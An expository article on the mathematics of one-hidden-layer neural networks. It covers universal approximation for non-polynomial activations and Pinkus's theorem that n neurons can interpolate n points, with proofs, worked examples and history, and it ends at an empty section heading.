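# Universal approximation and exact interpolation by networks with one hidden layer: Pinkus's theorem and its limits

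## Networks with one hidden layer, and two questions about them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. To turn a list of input numbers into an output, it repeatedly takes a weighted sum of inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. In a network with one hidden layer, units called hidden neurons each do this once to the same inputs, using their own weights, and the network's output is a weighted sum of their results. Since the late 1980s, mathematicians have asked two basic questions about such networks. Which functions can they approximate if the number of neurons can grow without limit? And how many neurons do they need to reproduce a finite table of data exactly? Both questions are about whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them.

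Allan Pinkus treated both questions in a survey, *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (Pinkus, 1999). MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an older name for this kind of network. The survey collects the mathematical results of the preceding decade and deliberately omits practical algorithms. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, still call it a "foundational reference". It shows that if the fixed curve is continuous and is not a polynomial, a network with n hidden neurons can take any n prescribed values at any n distinct points. The same condition on the curve also settles the first question, about approximation.

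### The formula and its parts

Write x for the input, a list of d numbers, and m for the number of hidden neurons. The network is the function

f(x) = Σ c_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), with the sum running over j = 1, …, m.

Here w_j is the list of d weights belonging to neuron j, and w_j·x is the sum of the input numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The number b_j is the neuron's bias. The activation σ is a function that takes one number to one number and is the same for every neuron. The output weight c_j multiplies the neuron's result before it is added to the total.

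The network's designer chooses σ and m in advance, and everything else is adjustable. Each hidden neuron has d weights, one bias and one output weight, so the network has m(d + 2) parameters, which Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, write as md + 2m. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784, and a network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 786,000 parameters. Only 1,000 of these are output weights, and the other 785,000 are the weights and biases inside the hidden neurons.

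Papers differ in how they count the layers of this network. Mukherjee and Talukdar count only hidden layers and call it a 1-layer network, while Madden and Thrampoulidis also count the output and call it a two-layer network. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, count the input as well, which makes three. All of them mean the formula above. Older papers tend to subtract a threshold inside the neuron, while newer ones add a bias, which is the threshold with its sign reversed. Restricting the formula to a single output loses no generality in principle, as Leshno and colleagues point out, because a function with several outputs is just several functions with one output each.

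A neuron's value depends on x only through the number w_j·x + b_j, so it stays constant when x moves at right angles to w_j. If the activation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the neuron's graph when x is two-dimensional is a sheet with one straight crease. The sheet is at height zero on one side of the crease and rises at a constant slope on the other. The weights determine the direction and steepness of the slope, and the bias shifts the crease. Adding m such sheets, some upside down because c_j may be negative, gives a surface made of flat pieces.

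Why a hidden layer at all? Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 had none. It output 1 if w·x + b was at least zero and 0 otherwise, and so could only separate inputs by a straight line (or, in more dimensions, a flat plane). The standard example of its weakness is XOR, the function of two binary inputs u and v that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron for XOR would need b < 0 to get (0, 0) right, and w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0 to get (1, 0) and (0, 1) right. Adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, and because b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must then be positive. But (1, 1) requires it to be negative. No choice of weights works. With one hidden layer of two neurons the difficulty disappears: writing ReLU(t) for the larger of t and 0, the function

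f(u, v) = ReLU(u + v) − 2·ReLU(u + v − 1)

takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

### Activations, and which of them are polynomials

A polynomial in one variable t is a finite sum of constant multiples of 1, t, t², t³ and so on. Pinkus's condition depends on this definition, so it is useful to check the common activations against it.

| Activation | Formula | Polynomial? |
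|---|---|---|
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | the larger of 0 and t | no |
| Hyperbolic tangent, tanh | (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/(eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ) | no |
| Logistic function | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | no |
| GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) | t·Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t | no |
| Step function | 1 if t ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | no |
| Square | t² | yes |

A polynomial that is not constant grows without bound in absolute value in both directions. Tanh and the logistic function stay between fixed limits, and GELU flattens out towards zero on the far left, so none of these is a polynomial. The step function is not a polynomial either, because it has a jump. The jump also excludes it from Pinkus's theorem, which is stated for continuous activations, but Leshno and colleagues had already proved an approximation theorem that covers many activations with jumps.

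ReLU is not a polynomial, although each of its two pieces, 0 and t, is one. A nonzero polynomial of degree k has at most k zeros, whereas ReLU is zero on an entire half-line and positive elsewhere. The method in Madden (2024), *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations*, covers tanh, arctan and GELU but not piecewise polynomials such as ReLU. Pinkus's condition excludes only polynomials, so it allows ReLU.

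Hutter's *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, a tutorial built on Pinkus's survey, lists the remaining activation, t², among historical activations with the remark "bad for shallow NNs". The square of w·x + b is a polynomial of degree two in the inputs, so a sum of such squares has degree at most two, however many neurons the network has.

### Coming close everywhere, and being exact at a few points

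Universal approximation is a property of an activation. An activation σ has it if, for every closed and bounded region K of the input space, every continuous function g on K and every error ε > 0, there are a number m and a choice of weights and biases such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for all x in K.

The error is the largest difference between the network and the function anywhere in the region, so an approximation fails if it is too far off even on a tiny part of the region. The number of neurons may depend on the function, the region and the allowed error, and it has no upper limit. Mathematicians describe this property by saying that the networks are dense in the continuous functions.

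Universal approximation can fail if the region is not both bounded and closed. If the region is the whole line and σ is tanh, a given network's outputs are at most |c₁| + … + |c_m| in absolute value, so the network cannot stay near the function g(x) = x as x grows. If the region is the interval from 0 to 1 without the endpoint 0, the function 1/x is continuous there but grows without bound near 0, while a network with a continuous activation stays bounded. Universal approximation therefore does not guarantee anything about inputs outside the chosen region.

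Interpolation starts from data instead of a function. The data are n distinct points x₁, …, x_n, each a list of d numbers, and n labels y₁, …, y_n. The network f interpolates the data if f(x_i) = y_i for every i. Its values at all other points are unrestricted. The labels need not follow any pattern and could even be random numbers.

A small example shows how far apart the two demands are. Let the target be g(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the data be the three points of its graph at 0, ½ and 1. The network with the single neuron ReLU(x + 0.001) equals x + 0.001 on the whole interval. As an approximation it is excellent, and it misses all three data points. Now consider the four-neuron network

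f(x) = ReLU(x) + 10,000·[ReLU(x − 0.1) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.3)].

The bracket is zero up to 0.1, rises to 0.1 at x = 0.2, returns to zero at 0.3 and stays there. The network therefore has exactly the right values at 0, ½ and 1, but its value at 0.2 is 1,000.2, where the target is 0.2. Shrinking the first network's error from 0.001 to a millionth or less does not by itself make the error zero at the data points. However many data points the second kind of network matches exactly, its values between them remain unconstrained. Hutter similarly describes interpolation as harder than approximation because it requires exact values at the data points, and easier because it constrains nothing elsewhere.

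Numerical analysts have long known that interpolation can behave wildly between data points, even without a contrived spike. Runge's function, 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1, is a smooth bell, but a polynomial that agrees with it at evenly spaced points oscillates near the ends of the interval, and the oscillations grow as the number of points increases. In *On the accuracy of interpolation based on single-layer artificial neural networks*, Auricchio, Belardo and colleagues (2023) tried networks with one hidden layer on the same function, using evenly spaced points, random points and the specially placed points that prevent these oscillations in polynomials. In every case the networks' error away from the data shrank as points and neurons were added. The experiment shows that an exact fit can also be a good approximation. It does not rule out bad interpolating networks, such as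 the one with the spike above, because the target functions were known and mostly well behaved, and the weights were chosen by one particular method.

### Fitting data as a linear system

The network's output is linear in the output weights c_j but nonlinear in the hidden weights w_j and biases b_j, which appear inside σ. So interpolation is much easier to analyse when the hidden weights and biases are held fixed and only the output weights may vary.

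With the hidden part fixed, every neuron has a definite output on every data point. Arrange these outputs in a table H with n rows and m columns, one row for each data point and one column for each neuron:

H_ij = σ(w_j·x_i + b_j).

This is the hidden-layer matrix. The network's value at data point i is H_i1 c₁ + … + H_im c_m, so the n requirements f(x_i) = y_i are n linear equations, Hc = y, in the m unknown output weights. The possible values of Hc are the linear combinations of the columns of H. A fixed hidden layer can therefore fit every set of labels on the given points if and only if H has rank n, meaning that no row of H is a linear combination of the other rows.

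The rank cannot exceed the number of columns, so a fixed hidden layer with fewer than n neurons must fail for some labels. If m = n and the rank is n, the matrix is invertible and the labels determine the output weights uniquely. Constantinescu and Popescu (2023) finish their version of Pinkus's proof this way in *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks*. With more than n neurons and rank n, infinitely many choices of output weights fit the labels. If two data points coincided, two rows of H would be equal and the rank would be less than n, which is why the theorem requires distinct points.

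The XOR network makes a good test. Its two neurons, ReLU(u + v) and ReLU(u + v − 1), give the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) the rows

| Point | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---:|---:|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The output weights 1 and −2 reproduce the XOR labels, although the rank is only 2, because somebody chose the hidden weights to suit these labels. For the labels 0, 1, 0, 0 the system has no solution, since the second and third rows are identical and the network must give those two points the same value. Adding neurons that depend only on u + v would not help, because their outputs at the two points would also be equal.

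Replacing u + v by u + 2v separates all four points. Take four neurons ReLU(u + 2v + b) with biases 1, 0, −1 and −2. The matrix becomes

| Point | b = 1 | b = 0 | b = −1 | b = −2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

and has rank 4. Whatever the labels are, the first row gives c₁, the second then gives c₂, and so on down. For the labels 0, 1, 0, 0 the output weights come out as 0, 1, −2 and 1. The network has 16 parameters in all, but 12 of them were in place before anyone looked at the labels.

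Auricchio and colleagues fitted their networks this way, using a procedure called Extreme Learning Machine, which draws the hidden weights at random and then solves a linear problem for the output weights alone. Pinkus's theorem on data amounts to a claim about the rank of the hidden-layer matrix H. If the activation is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any n distinct points, some choice of n hidden neurons makes H invertible.

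## Why a non-polynomial activation is enough to approximate any continuous function

By the late 1980s, engineers had applied networks with hidden layers to a wide range of problems, often with impressive results, but had no theory of how far this success would extend. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, asked whether the success reflected "some deep and fundamental approximation capability" or only selective reporting and lucky choices of problem. Three groups answered the mathematical part of this question in 1989. All found that one hidden layer is enough, under different assumptions about the activation.

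### The conditions of 1989 and 1991

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, assumed that the activation is continuous and sigmoidal, which means that it tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. The logistic function is the usual example, but a sigmoidal function can also decrease in places. Funahashi independently proved the same result for continuous sigmoidal activations that never decrease. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White also required that the activation never decrease, but they did not require continuity, so their theorem also covers the step function.

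Cybenko's proof makes it easy to see where the assumption enters. Suppose that networks could not come close to every continuous function on the unit cube. Standard theorems of functional analysis then supply a way of spreading positive and negative mass over the cube, not zero everywhere, against which every neuron totals zero:

∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for all w and b,

where μ stands for the mass. Now multiply w and b by a very large number. A sigmoidal neuron turns into something close to a step, equal to 1 on one side of the plane w·x + b = 0 and to 0 on the other. So the total mass on each side of every plane must be zero, and therefore also the mass in every slab between two parallel planes. Adding up thin slabs gives close approximations to the waves cos(w·x) and sin(w·x), so the mass totals zero against every wave as well. Only a mass that is zero everywhere has this property, which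 contradicts the starting point.

In a different proof, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White first allowed networks to multiply the outputs of neurons, because density then follows almost immediately from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. They then removed the products by using cosines, since cos α · cos β is half the sum of cos(α + β) and cos(α − β), and showed that sums of neurons with a squashing activation can approximate a cosine on a bounded interval.

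Two years later, Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, assumed only that the activation is continuous, bounded and not constant. These conditions allow the sine function, which has no limits at infinity, but still exclude ReLU, which is unbounded. However, ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is 0 for t ≤ 0, rises to 1 at t = 1 and stays there. Hornik and colleagues list this ramp as an example of a squashing function, so two ReLU neurons can replace one squashing neuron, and universal approximation for ReLU follows from the 1989 theorem. But such arguments handle one activation at a time and do not identify the property on which universal approximation depends.

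### The theorem of 1993 and a paper of 1944

Leshno and colleagues proved that a continuous activation σ makes universal approximation possible if and only if σ is not a polynomial. The result assumes that neurons have biases. σ does not need to be bounded or monotonic, or to have limits at infinity. The table shows which activations each group's main theorem on continuous functions covers directly.

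| Theorem | Condition on σ | Step | Sine | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybenko, 1989 | continuous, limits 0 and 1 | no | no | no |
| Funahashi, 1989 | continuous, never decreasing, limits 0 and 1 | no | no | no |
| Hornik and colleagues, 1989 | never decreasing, limits 0 and 1 | yes | no | no |
| Hornik, 1991 | continuous, bounded, not constant | no | yes | no |
| Leshno and colleagues, 1993 | not a polynomial; some jumps allowed | yes | yes | yes |

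Others came close to the same result. *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function over non-compact domains* (2024) also credits Mhaskar and Micchelli, and Chen and Chen, with extending universal approximation to non-polynomial activations.

The French mathematician Laurent Schwartz proved the core of the theorem almost fifty years earlier. In *Sur certaines familles non fondamentales de fonctions continues* (1944), he asked for which continuous functions U the combinations of scaled and shifted copies, U(λx + ξ), fail to approximate some continuous function. He showed that such a U must satisfy a certain type of differential equation or be a limit of functions that do. In one variable, the equation requires some derivative of U to be zero, so U is a polynomial. If λ is a hidden weight and ξ is a bias, this is the 1993 theorem for networks with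 a single input.

Schwartz's note is not about neural networks, but Hutter lists it as the first proof of the universality theorem. Pinkus, in *Some Density Problems in Multivariate Approximation*, describes the result as "little known". Hutter's credit is fair for networks with one input. With several inputs, Schwartz's functions are not neurons, because U depends on all the coordinates together and λ scales them all equally, whereas a neuron applies a function of one variable to a weighted sum of the inputs. Extending the result to several inputs requires a separate argument about ridge functions.

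### Why a polynomial activation fails

Just as sums of squaring neurons never exceed degree two, a polynomial activation of degree p yields only polynomials of degree at most p. To see that this rules out approximation, take σ(t) = t² and a single input. Every polynomial f of degree at most two satisfies

f(1) − 3f(⅓) + 3f(−⅓) − f(−1) = 0.

For the function t³, the same combination equals 16/9. If a network stays within ε of t³ at these four points, its combination can differ from 16/9 by at most (1 + 3 + 3 + 1)ε = 8ε. Since the network's combination is zero, ε must be at least 2/9. A network of squaring neurons therefore can't approximate t³ on the interval from −1 to 1 with a maximum error below 2/9, however many neurons it has.

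The numbers 1, −3, 3 and −1, placed at the four points, are an example of the positive and negative mass in Cybenko's proof. If we multiply any neuron's output at each point by the number there, the four products add up to zero. For a polynomial activation of degree p, a similar set of masses on p + 2 evenly spaced points has the same effect. The rest of the theorem amounts to showing that no arrangement of positive and negative mass does this for a continuous activation that isn't a polynomial.

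### From many inputs to one

A ridge function has the form g(a·x), where a is a fixed direction and g is any function of one variable. Every neuron is a ridge function, with g equal to a shifted copy of the activation. According to Pinkus's *Ridge Functions*, the name comes from a 1975 paper by Logan and Shepp on computerized tomography. In the study of differential equations, ridge functions are called plane waves.

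Sums of ridge functions can approximate any continuous function of d variables. The reason is that they include all polynomials. For two inputs u and v, for instance,

uv = ¼(u + v)² − ¼(u − v)²,

so the product of the inputs, which is not itself a ridge function, is a sum of two. In the same way, every product of powers of the inputs is a combination of powers of weighted sums. Polynomials in d variables come within any chosen error of any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, by Weierstrass's theorem in its version for several variables, and so sums of ridge functions do too. Lin and Pinkus, in *Approximation of Multivariate Functions*, give a short proof along these lines.

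They also report that, for two inputs, a collection of different directions is enough if and only if it is infinite, which they trace to an article by Vostrecov and Kreines from the early 1960s. A fixed finite number of directions is still not enough when the directions can depend on the target function. Since the neurons of a network with m hidden neurons point in at most m directions, no fixed number of neurons is enough to approximate every continuous function of two or more inputs to within any given error, whatever the continuous activation.

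Ridge functions reduce the theorem to networks with one input. Suppose that such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval. For any continuous function of d variables and any allowed error ε, some sum of ridge functions g₁(a₁·x) + … + g_r(a_r·x) is within ε/2 of the function on the region. Because the region is bounded, each weighted sum a_i·x stays in a bounded interval, and on that interval a network with one input can match g_i to within ε/(2r). The r errors add up to at most ε/2, so the total error is at most ε. Replacing t with a_i·x turns each neuron σ(λt + b) in these small networks into σ(λa_i·x + b), which is an ordinary neuron with weights λa_i.

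### Powers of t from neighbouring neurons

Let the network have one input t, and suppose for now that σ has derivatives of every order, as tanh, the logistic function and GELU do. Take two neurons with the same bias and nearly equal weights, λ and λ + h, subtract one from the other and divide by h:

[σ((λ + h)t + b) − σ(λt + b)] / h.

This is a network with two hidden neurons and output weights 1/h and −1/h. As h approaches 0, it converges on every bounded interval to the derivative of σ(λt + b) with respect to the weight λ, which is tσ′(λt + b) by the chain rule. At λ = 0, this derivative equals σ′(b)t, a constant multiple of t.

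Taking differences k times in succession gives the k-th derivative with respect to the weight. At λ = 0 it equals

t^k · σ^(k)(b),

where σ^(k) is the k-th derivative of the activation. The networks that converge to it have k + 1 neurons with hidden weights 0, h, 2h, …, kh. If σ^(k)(b) is not zero, dividing by it leaves the pure power t^k. Here the condition on the activation comes in. If the k-th derivative of σ were zero at every b, σ would be a polynomial of degree less than k. Since σ is not a polynomial, for every k there is a bias at which the k-th derivative is not zero, and networks can therefore come as close as desired to every power of t, and to every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials come as close as desired to every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, which completes the proof for smooth activations.

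Hutter's version uses the slightly stronger fact that, for a smooth non-polynomial activation, there is a single bias at which all the derivatives are nonzero. The same k + 1 neurons can then approximate every power up to t^k, and therefore any polynomial of degree k, as closely as desired.

The exponential function makes a convenient example, because all its derivatives at 0 equal 1. To obtain t², take second differences, placed symmetrically around the weight 0:

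(σ(ht) − 2σ(0) + σ(−ht)) / h², with σ = exp.

With h = 0.1, this is a network of three neurons with hidden weights 0.1, 0 and −0.1, zero biases, and output weights 100, −200 and 100. At t = 1 the three terms are about 110.517, −200 and 90.484. Their sum is about 1.00083, while t² is 1. Between −1 and 1, the error is largest at the two ends.

| h | Output weights | Network at t = 1 | Error |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
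| 1 | 1, −2, 1 | 1.08616 | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 100, −200, 100 | 1.00083 | 0.00083 |
| 0.01 | 10,000, −20,000, 10,000 | 1.0000083 | 0.0000083 |

Dividing h by ten divides the error by about a hundred but multiplies the output weights by a hundred. Higher powers need larger weights. For t⁵ and h = 0.1, the largest output weight in the construction is a million. The network's output stays moderate only because very large terms almost cancel.

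The bias cannot always be zero. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), the three terms would sum to zero if the biases were zero. At b = 0.5, the second derivative of tanh is about −0.73, so giving all three neurons that bias and dividing by −0.73 produces t² again.

Combined with the identity for uv, the same construction multiplies two inputs. Apply it to u + v and to u − v, subtract and divide by four. The constant terms cancel, and four neurons remain:

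25·[exp(0.1(u + v)) + exp(−0.1(u + v)) − exp(0.1(u − v)) − exp(−0.1(u − v))].

At u = v = 1 this equals about 1.0033, and the exact product is 1. The curvature of the activation is enough to approximate multiplication, even though no part of a network with one hidden layer multiplies one input by another.

All the hidden weights in this argument lie close to zero. In *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, Pinkus concludes that σ only needs to be smooth and not a polynomial on some open interval, even if the biases are confined to this interval and the hidden weights to any set of values that tends to zero. The argument therefore does not depend on how σ behaves far from this interval, which was the whole basis of Cybenko's proof.

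### Activations with corners

For ReLU the derivative argument gives nothing directly. ReLU has no derivative at 0, and everywhere else its second and higher derivatives are zero. The remedy is to smooth the activation first. Choose a function φ that has derivatives of every order and is zero outside a bounded interval, a smooth bump for example, and form

σ_φ(t) = ∫ σ(t − s) φ(s) ds.

This is the convolution of σ and φ, a weighted blend of shifted copies of σ. It has derivatives of every order because φ does. It is also a limit of networks with activation σ, because a sum over closely spaced values s₁, s₂, … approximates the integral. Each term of the sum is a neuron σ(t − s_i) with hidden weight 1, bias −s_i and an output weight equal to φ(s_i) times the spacing. Networks with the original σ can therefore approximate anything that networks with activation σ_φ can. If σ_φ is not a polynomial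 for at least one φ, the derivative argument applies to that σ_φ and the theorem follows.

The second derivative of the smoothed ReLU is φ, which is zero outside an interval but not zero everywhere. No polynomial has such a second derivative, so the smoothed ReLU is not a polynomial, which completes the proof for ReLU.

For an arbitrary continuous σ, the proof must still rule out the case where σ is not a polynomial but every smoothed version σ_φ is. In that case, the degree of σ_φ might depend on φ and have no upper limit. Let V_k be the set of functions φ that vanish outside one fixed interval and for which σ_φ has degree at most k. Each V_k is closed under sums, multiples and limits, and V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on together contain every φ that vanishes outside the interval. Leshno and colleagues then use Baire's category theorem. It implies that if a complete space, one from which no limits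 are missing, is the union of a sequence of closed sets, then at least one of them contains a whole ball, that is, some member φ₀ and everything within a certain distance of it.

Suppose V_p contains such a ball around φ₀. For any function ψ on the interval, φ₀ + δψ lies in the ball if δ > 0 is small enough. Both φ₀ and φ₀ + δψ are then in V_p, and so is ψ, which is their difference divided by δ. So σ_φ is a polynomial of degree at most p for every φ on the interval. The same bound holds on other intervals, because shifting φ only shifts σ_φ, and a wide φ is a sum of narrow ones. Now let φ be a bump of area 1. As φ narrows, σ_φ converges to σ on every bounded interval. A limit of polynomials of degree at most p is also a polynomial of degree at most p, so σ would be a polynomial, contrary to assumption.

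Leshno and colleagues called the common limit on the degrees a folklore result and were surprised not to find it in the literature. The 2024 textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* still organises the proof the same way, with smoothing first, then a common limit on the degrees, and then the step from one input to many.

Schwartz had managed without Baire's theorem. His proof, like Cybenko's, assumes that approximation fails and starts from a mass μ against which every σ(λt + b) totals zero. The smoothed functions σ_φ(λt + b) then total zero as well. Since μ is not zero everywhere and polynomials approximate all continuous functions, there is a power t^p for which ∫ t^p dμ(t) is not zero. Differentiating the equation ∫ σ_φ(λt + b) dμ(t) = 0 p times with respect to λ, and then setting λ = 0, gives

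σ_φ^(p)(b) · ∫ t^p dμ(t) = 0 for every b.

The integral is not zero, so the p-th derivative of σ_φ must be zero, and σ_φ is a polynomial of degree less than p. Since p depends only on μ, this bound on the degree is the same for every φ. The 1993 proof uses Baire's theorem to get such a common bound. Schwartz's argument is shorter, but it doesn't construct a network, whereas the later proof does so using differences of neurons.

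### What the theorem asserts

The guarantee holds only on a closed, bounded region, as the exponential network for t² illustrates. With h = 0.1, the network is accurate to within a thousandth between −1 and 1, but at t = 10 it gives 108.6 instead of 100, and farther out it grows exponentially. A smaller h widens the range on which the network is accurate, but the range stays bounded. For continuous functions that fade to zero at infinity, van Nuland proves in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* that networks with one hidden layer can approximate them uniformly on the whole space. The activation must be continuous and non-polynomial and must approach a polynomial in each direction, as ReLU and the logistic function do.

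The theorem puts no upper limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights. Cybenko states both reservations, and Hornik and colleagues note that their results do not address how many units a given accuracy requires. They nevertheless concluded that any failure in an application must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. This reasoning is sound for continuous targets on bounded regions, but the three causes cover most of what could go wrong. Their other conclusion, that the practical successes of networks reflect universal approximation and are not flukes, is harder to accept. Polynomials and sums of sines and cosines are also universal approximators, so this property cannot explain why networks would do better than these much older methods.

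The theorem also doesn't provide a procedure for finding the weights. The proofs by Cybenko and Schwartz are by contradiction and give no weights. The derivative argument does give weights, but it requires a polynomial already close to the target, and finding one requires knowing the target throughout the region. Someone training a network usually knows the target only at the data points. Leshno and colleagues write in their introduction that their paper "does not concern learning".

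## Pinkus's theorem: fitting n data points exactly with n neurons

Pinkus shows in Theorem 5.1 of *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* that n hidden neurons are always enough for a network to match a target function exactly at n data points. If the function is known only at those points, we cannot check how close the network comes to it elsewhere.

The theorem assumes that the activation σ is continuous and not a polynomial. Take any n distinct points x₁, …, x_n in d dimensions and any n real labels y₁, …, y_n. Then there are weights w₁, …, w_n, biases b₁, …, b_n and output weights c₁, …, c_n such that

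c₁σ(w₁·x_i + b₁) + … + c_nσ(w_n·x_i + b_n) = y_i for every i from 1 to n.

The number of neurons depends only on the number of data points, not on the number of inputs d, the irregularity of the labels or the choice of activation.

Pinkus adds that all the weight lists w_j can have length 1, provided that σ is not mean-periodic. A continuous function of one variable is mean-periodic if combinations of its shifted copies, without any rescaling, fail to approximate some continuous function. The sine is mean-periodic because every shifted sine is a combination of sin t and cos t. With a single input, a weight of length 1 is either 1 or −1, so the hidden-layer matrix of sine neurons with such weights has rank at most 2, and the neurons cannot fit arbitrary labels at three points. A bounded, continuous, non-constant activation is not mean-periodic if it has a limit at ∞ or −∞, as tanh and the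 logistic function do. Only the hidden weights are restricted to length 1; the biases and output weights can still be large.

### What earlier results assumed

Similar counts for neurons that output one of two values are much older. Sartori and Antsaklis (1991), in *A Simple Method to Derive Bounds on the Size*, review proofs by Nilsson, who needed n − 1 hidden neurons, and by Baum, who needed n. Both assumed two-valued labels and points in general position, which in the plane means that no three of them lie on a line. They looked for planes that separate the data points and read the hidden weights off the equations of these planes.

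Sartori and Antsaklis replaced the search for planes with a condition on a matrix. Their network adds a constant to the output, which adds a column of ones to the hidden-layer matrix. If the enlarged matrix has rank n, then n linear equations give the output weights for any labels, and n − 1 hidden neurons are enough. Their example has 28 patterns, seven letters in four positions each, on a four-by-four grid of black or white cells. The task was to separate X, T, C and U from L, J and H, which no single plane can do. Their method uses 27 hidden neurons with tanh as the activation.

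The weak point is the claim that suitable hidden weights exist. For the step-like sign function, Sartori and Antsaklis relied on the earlier proofs. For other activations, they argued that the relevant determinants are zero only for special weights, so almost any weights would do. This assumes that the determinants are not zero for all weights. With one input and σ(t) = t², every neuron's outputs on the data are a linear combination of three columns, with entries 1, t_i and t_i². The rank is therefore at most 3, so every choice of weights fails when there are four or more data points. Even for the sign function, "almost any" is too strong. If the biases are so large that every neuron outputs 1 on every data point, the rank is 1, and it stays 1 under small changes to the weights.

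Later proofs covered whole classes of activations. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Ito and Saito proved the interpolation theorem in 1996 for continuous activations that never decrease and have limits 0 at −∞ and 1 at +∞. In a separate 1996 paper, *Nonlinearity creates linear independence*, Ito studied when scaled, shifted and rotated copies of a neuron are linearly independent, and noted that ad hoc methods can prove this for most of the usual activations. In 1998 Huang and Babri dropped the requirement that the activation never decrease, but still assumed that it is bounded and has a limit at −∞ or +∞.

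These conditions exclude the sine and ReLU. A ramp made of two ReLU neurons satisfies them, but a network built from n ramps has 2n neurons. Pinkus's theorem shows that n neurons are enough for ReLU too. It requires only that a continuous activation not be a polynomial, which is the same condition as for universal approximation.

### From points in space to numbers on a line

Pinkus's proof first reduces each data point x_i from d coordinates to a single number t_i = w·x_i, where w is a list of weights. This works as long as the n numbers are all different. Two of them, t_i and t_j, are equal only if w is perpendicular to x_i − x_j. For each pair of points, the unsuitable choices of w therefore form a flat set through the origin with one dimension fewer than the whole space (a line if d is 2, a plane if d is 3). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and finitely many such sets cannot fill the space,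 so a suitable w exists. Hutter points out that a randomly drawn direction works with probability one.

Now give every neuron a multiple of this one direction, w_j = λ_j w. The output of neuron j on data point i becomes

H_ij = σ(λ_j t_i + b_j),

and d has disappeared from the problem. What remains is to find n pairs (λ_j, b_j) for which this matrix is invertible.

With 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, the network has 786,000 parameters, but the construction chooses only 784 numbers for w and three for each neuron, or 3,784 in all. Fewer than n neurons can often fit n points exactly if the hidden weights are also adapted to the labels, and Madden shows how far networks with two hidden layers can reduce the number of neurons.

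### Why suitable neurons exist

Every pair (λ, b) describes a possible neuron, and every possible neuron supplies a column of n numbers, its outputs at t₁, …, t_n. Suppose that no n of these columns are linearly independent. Then all the columns together span less than the n-dimensional space of possible label lists, and some list of numbers μ₁, …, μ_n, not all zero, is at right angles to every one of them:

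μ₁σ(λt₁ + b) + … + μ_nσ(λt_n + b) = 0 for all λ and b.

In other words, the n functions σ(λt_i + b) of the two variables λ and b are linearly dependent. The proof has to show that this is impossible.

The equation holds for every single neuron, so it also holds for every weighted sum of neurons. Every network g with one input and activation σ, however large, therefore satisfies

μ₁g(t₁) + … + μ_n g(t_n) = 0.

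This contradicts universal approximation. Let h be a continuous function that equals 1 at each t_i with a positive μ_i and −1 at each t_i with a negative μ_i. For h, the left-hand side is S = |μ₁| + … + |μ_n| > 0. By universal approximation, some network g is within ½ of h on an interval that contains all the t_i. Replacing h with g changes the sum by at most S/2, so the sum for g is at least S/2 and cannot be zero. Hence no such numbers μ_i exist, n of the columns are linearly independent, and the corresponding neurons make H invertible. Solving Hc = y then gives the output weights for any labels.

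For squaring neurons such numbers do exist, so these neurons can fit four labels at the points 1, ⅓, −⅓ and −1 only if y₁ − 3y₂ + 3y₃ − y₄ = 0. Almost all choices of labels violate this equation.

A collection of functions can approximate every continuous function as closely as desired and still be unable to match some values exactly. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives the example of all continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose value at 0 is rational. These functions come as close as desired to every continuous function on the interval, but none of them takes the value √2 at 0. Networks differ from this collection because any weighted sum of networks is again a network. The lists of values that they can take at n points therefore form a linear subspace of n-dimensional space, like a line or a plane through the origin. If this subspace were smaller than the whole space,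 some lists would lie at a positive distance from it. Universal approximation rules this out, so the subspace is the whole space.

The same reasoning explains why the number of neurons is n, although the approximation theorem sets no limit on the size of g. The proof uses g only to rule out a dependence, and none of its neurons need appear in the final network. Once the columns span an n-dimensional space, n well-chosen columns are enough. Any existing network can be reduced in a similar way. If a network has a million neurons, 100 or fewer of them, with new output weights, can exactly reproduce its values on 100 data points, although the smaller network may behave quite differently everywhere else.

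### One neuron at a time, with an output bias

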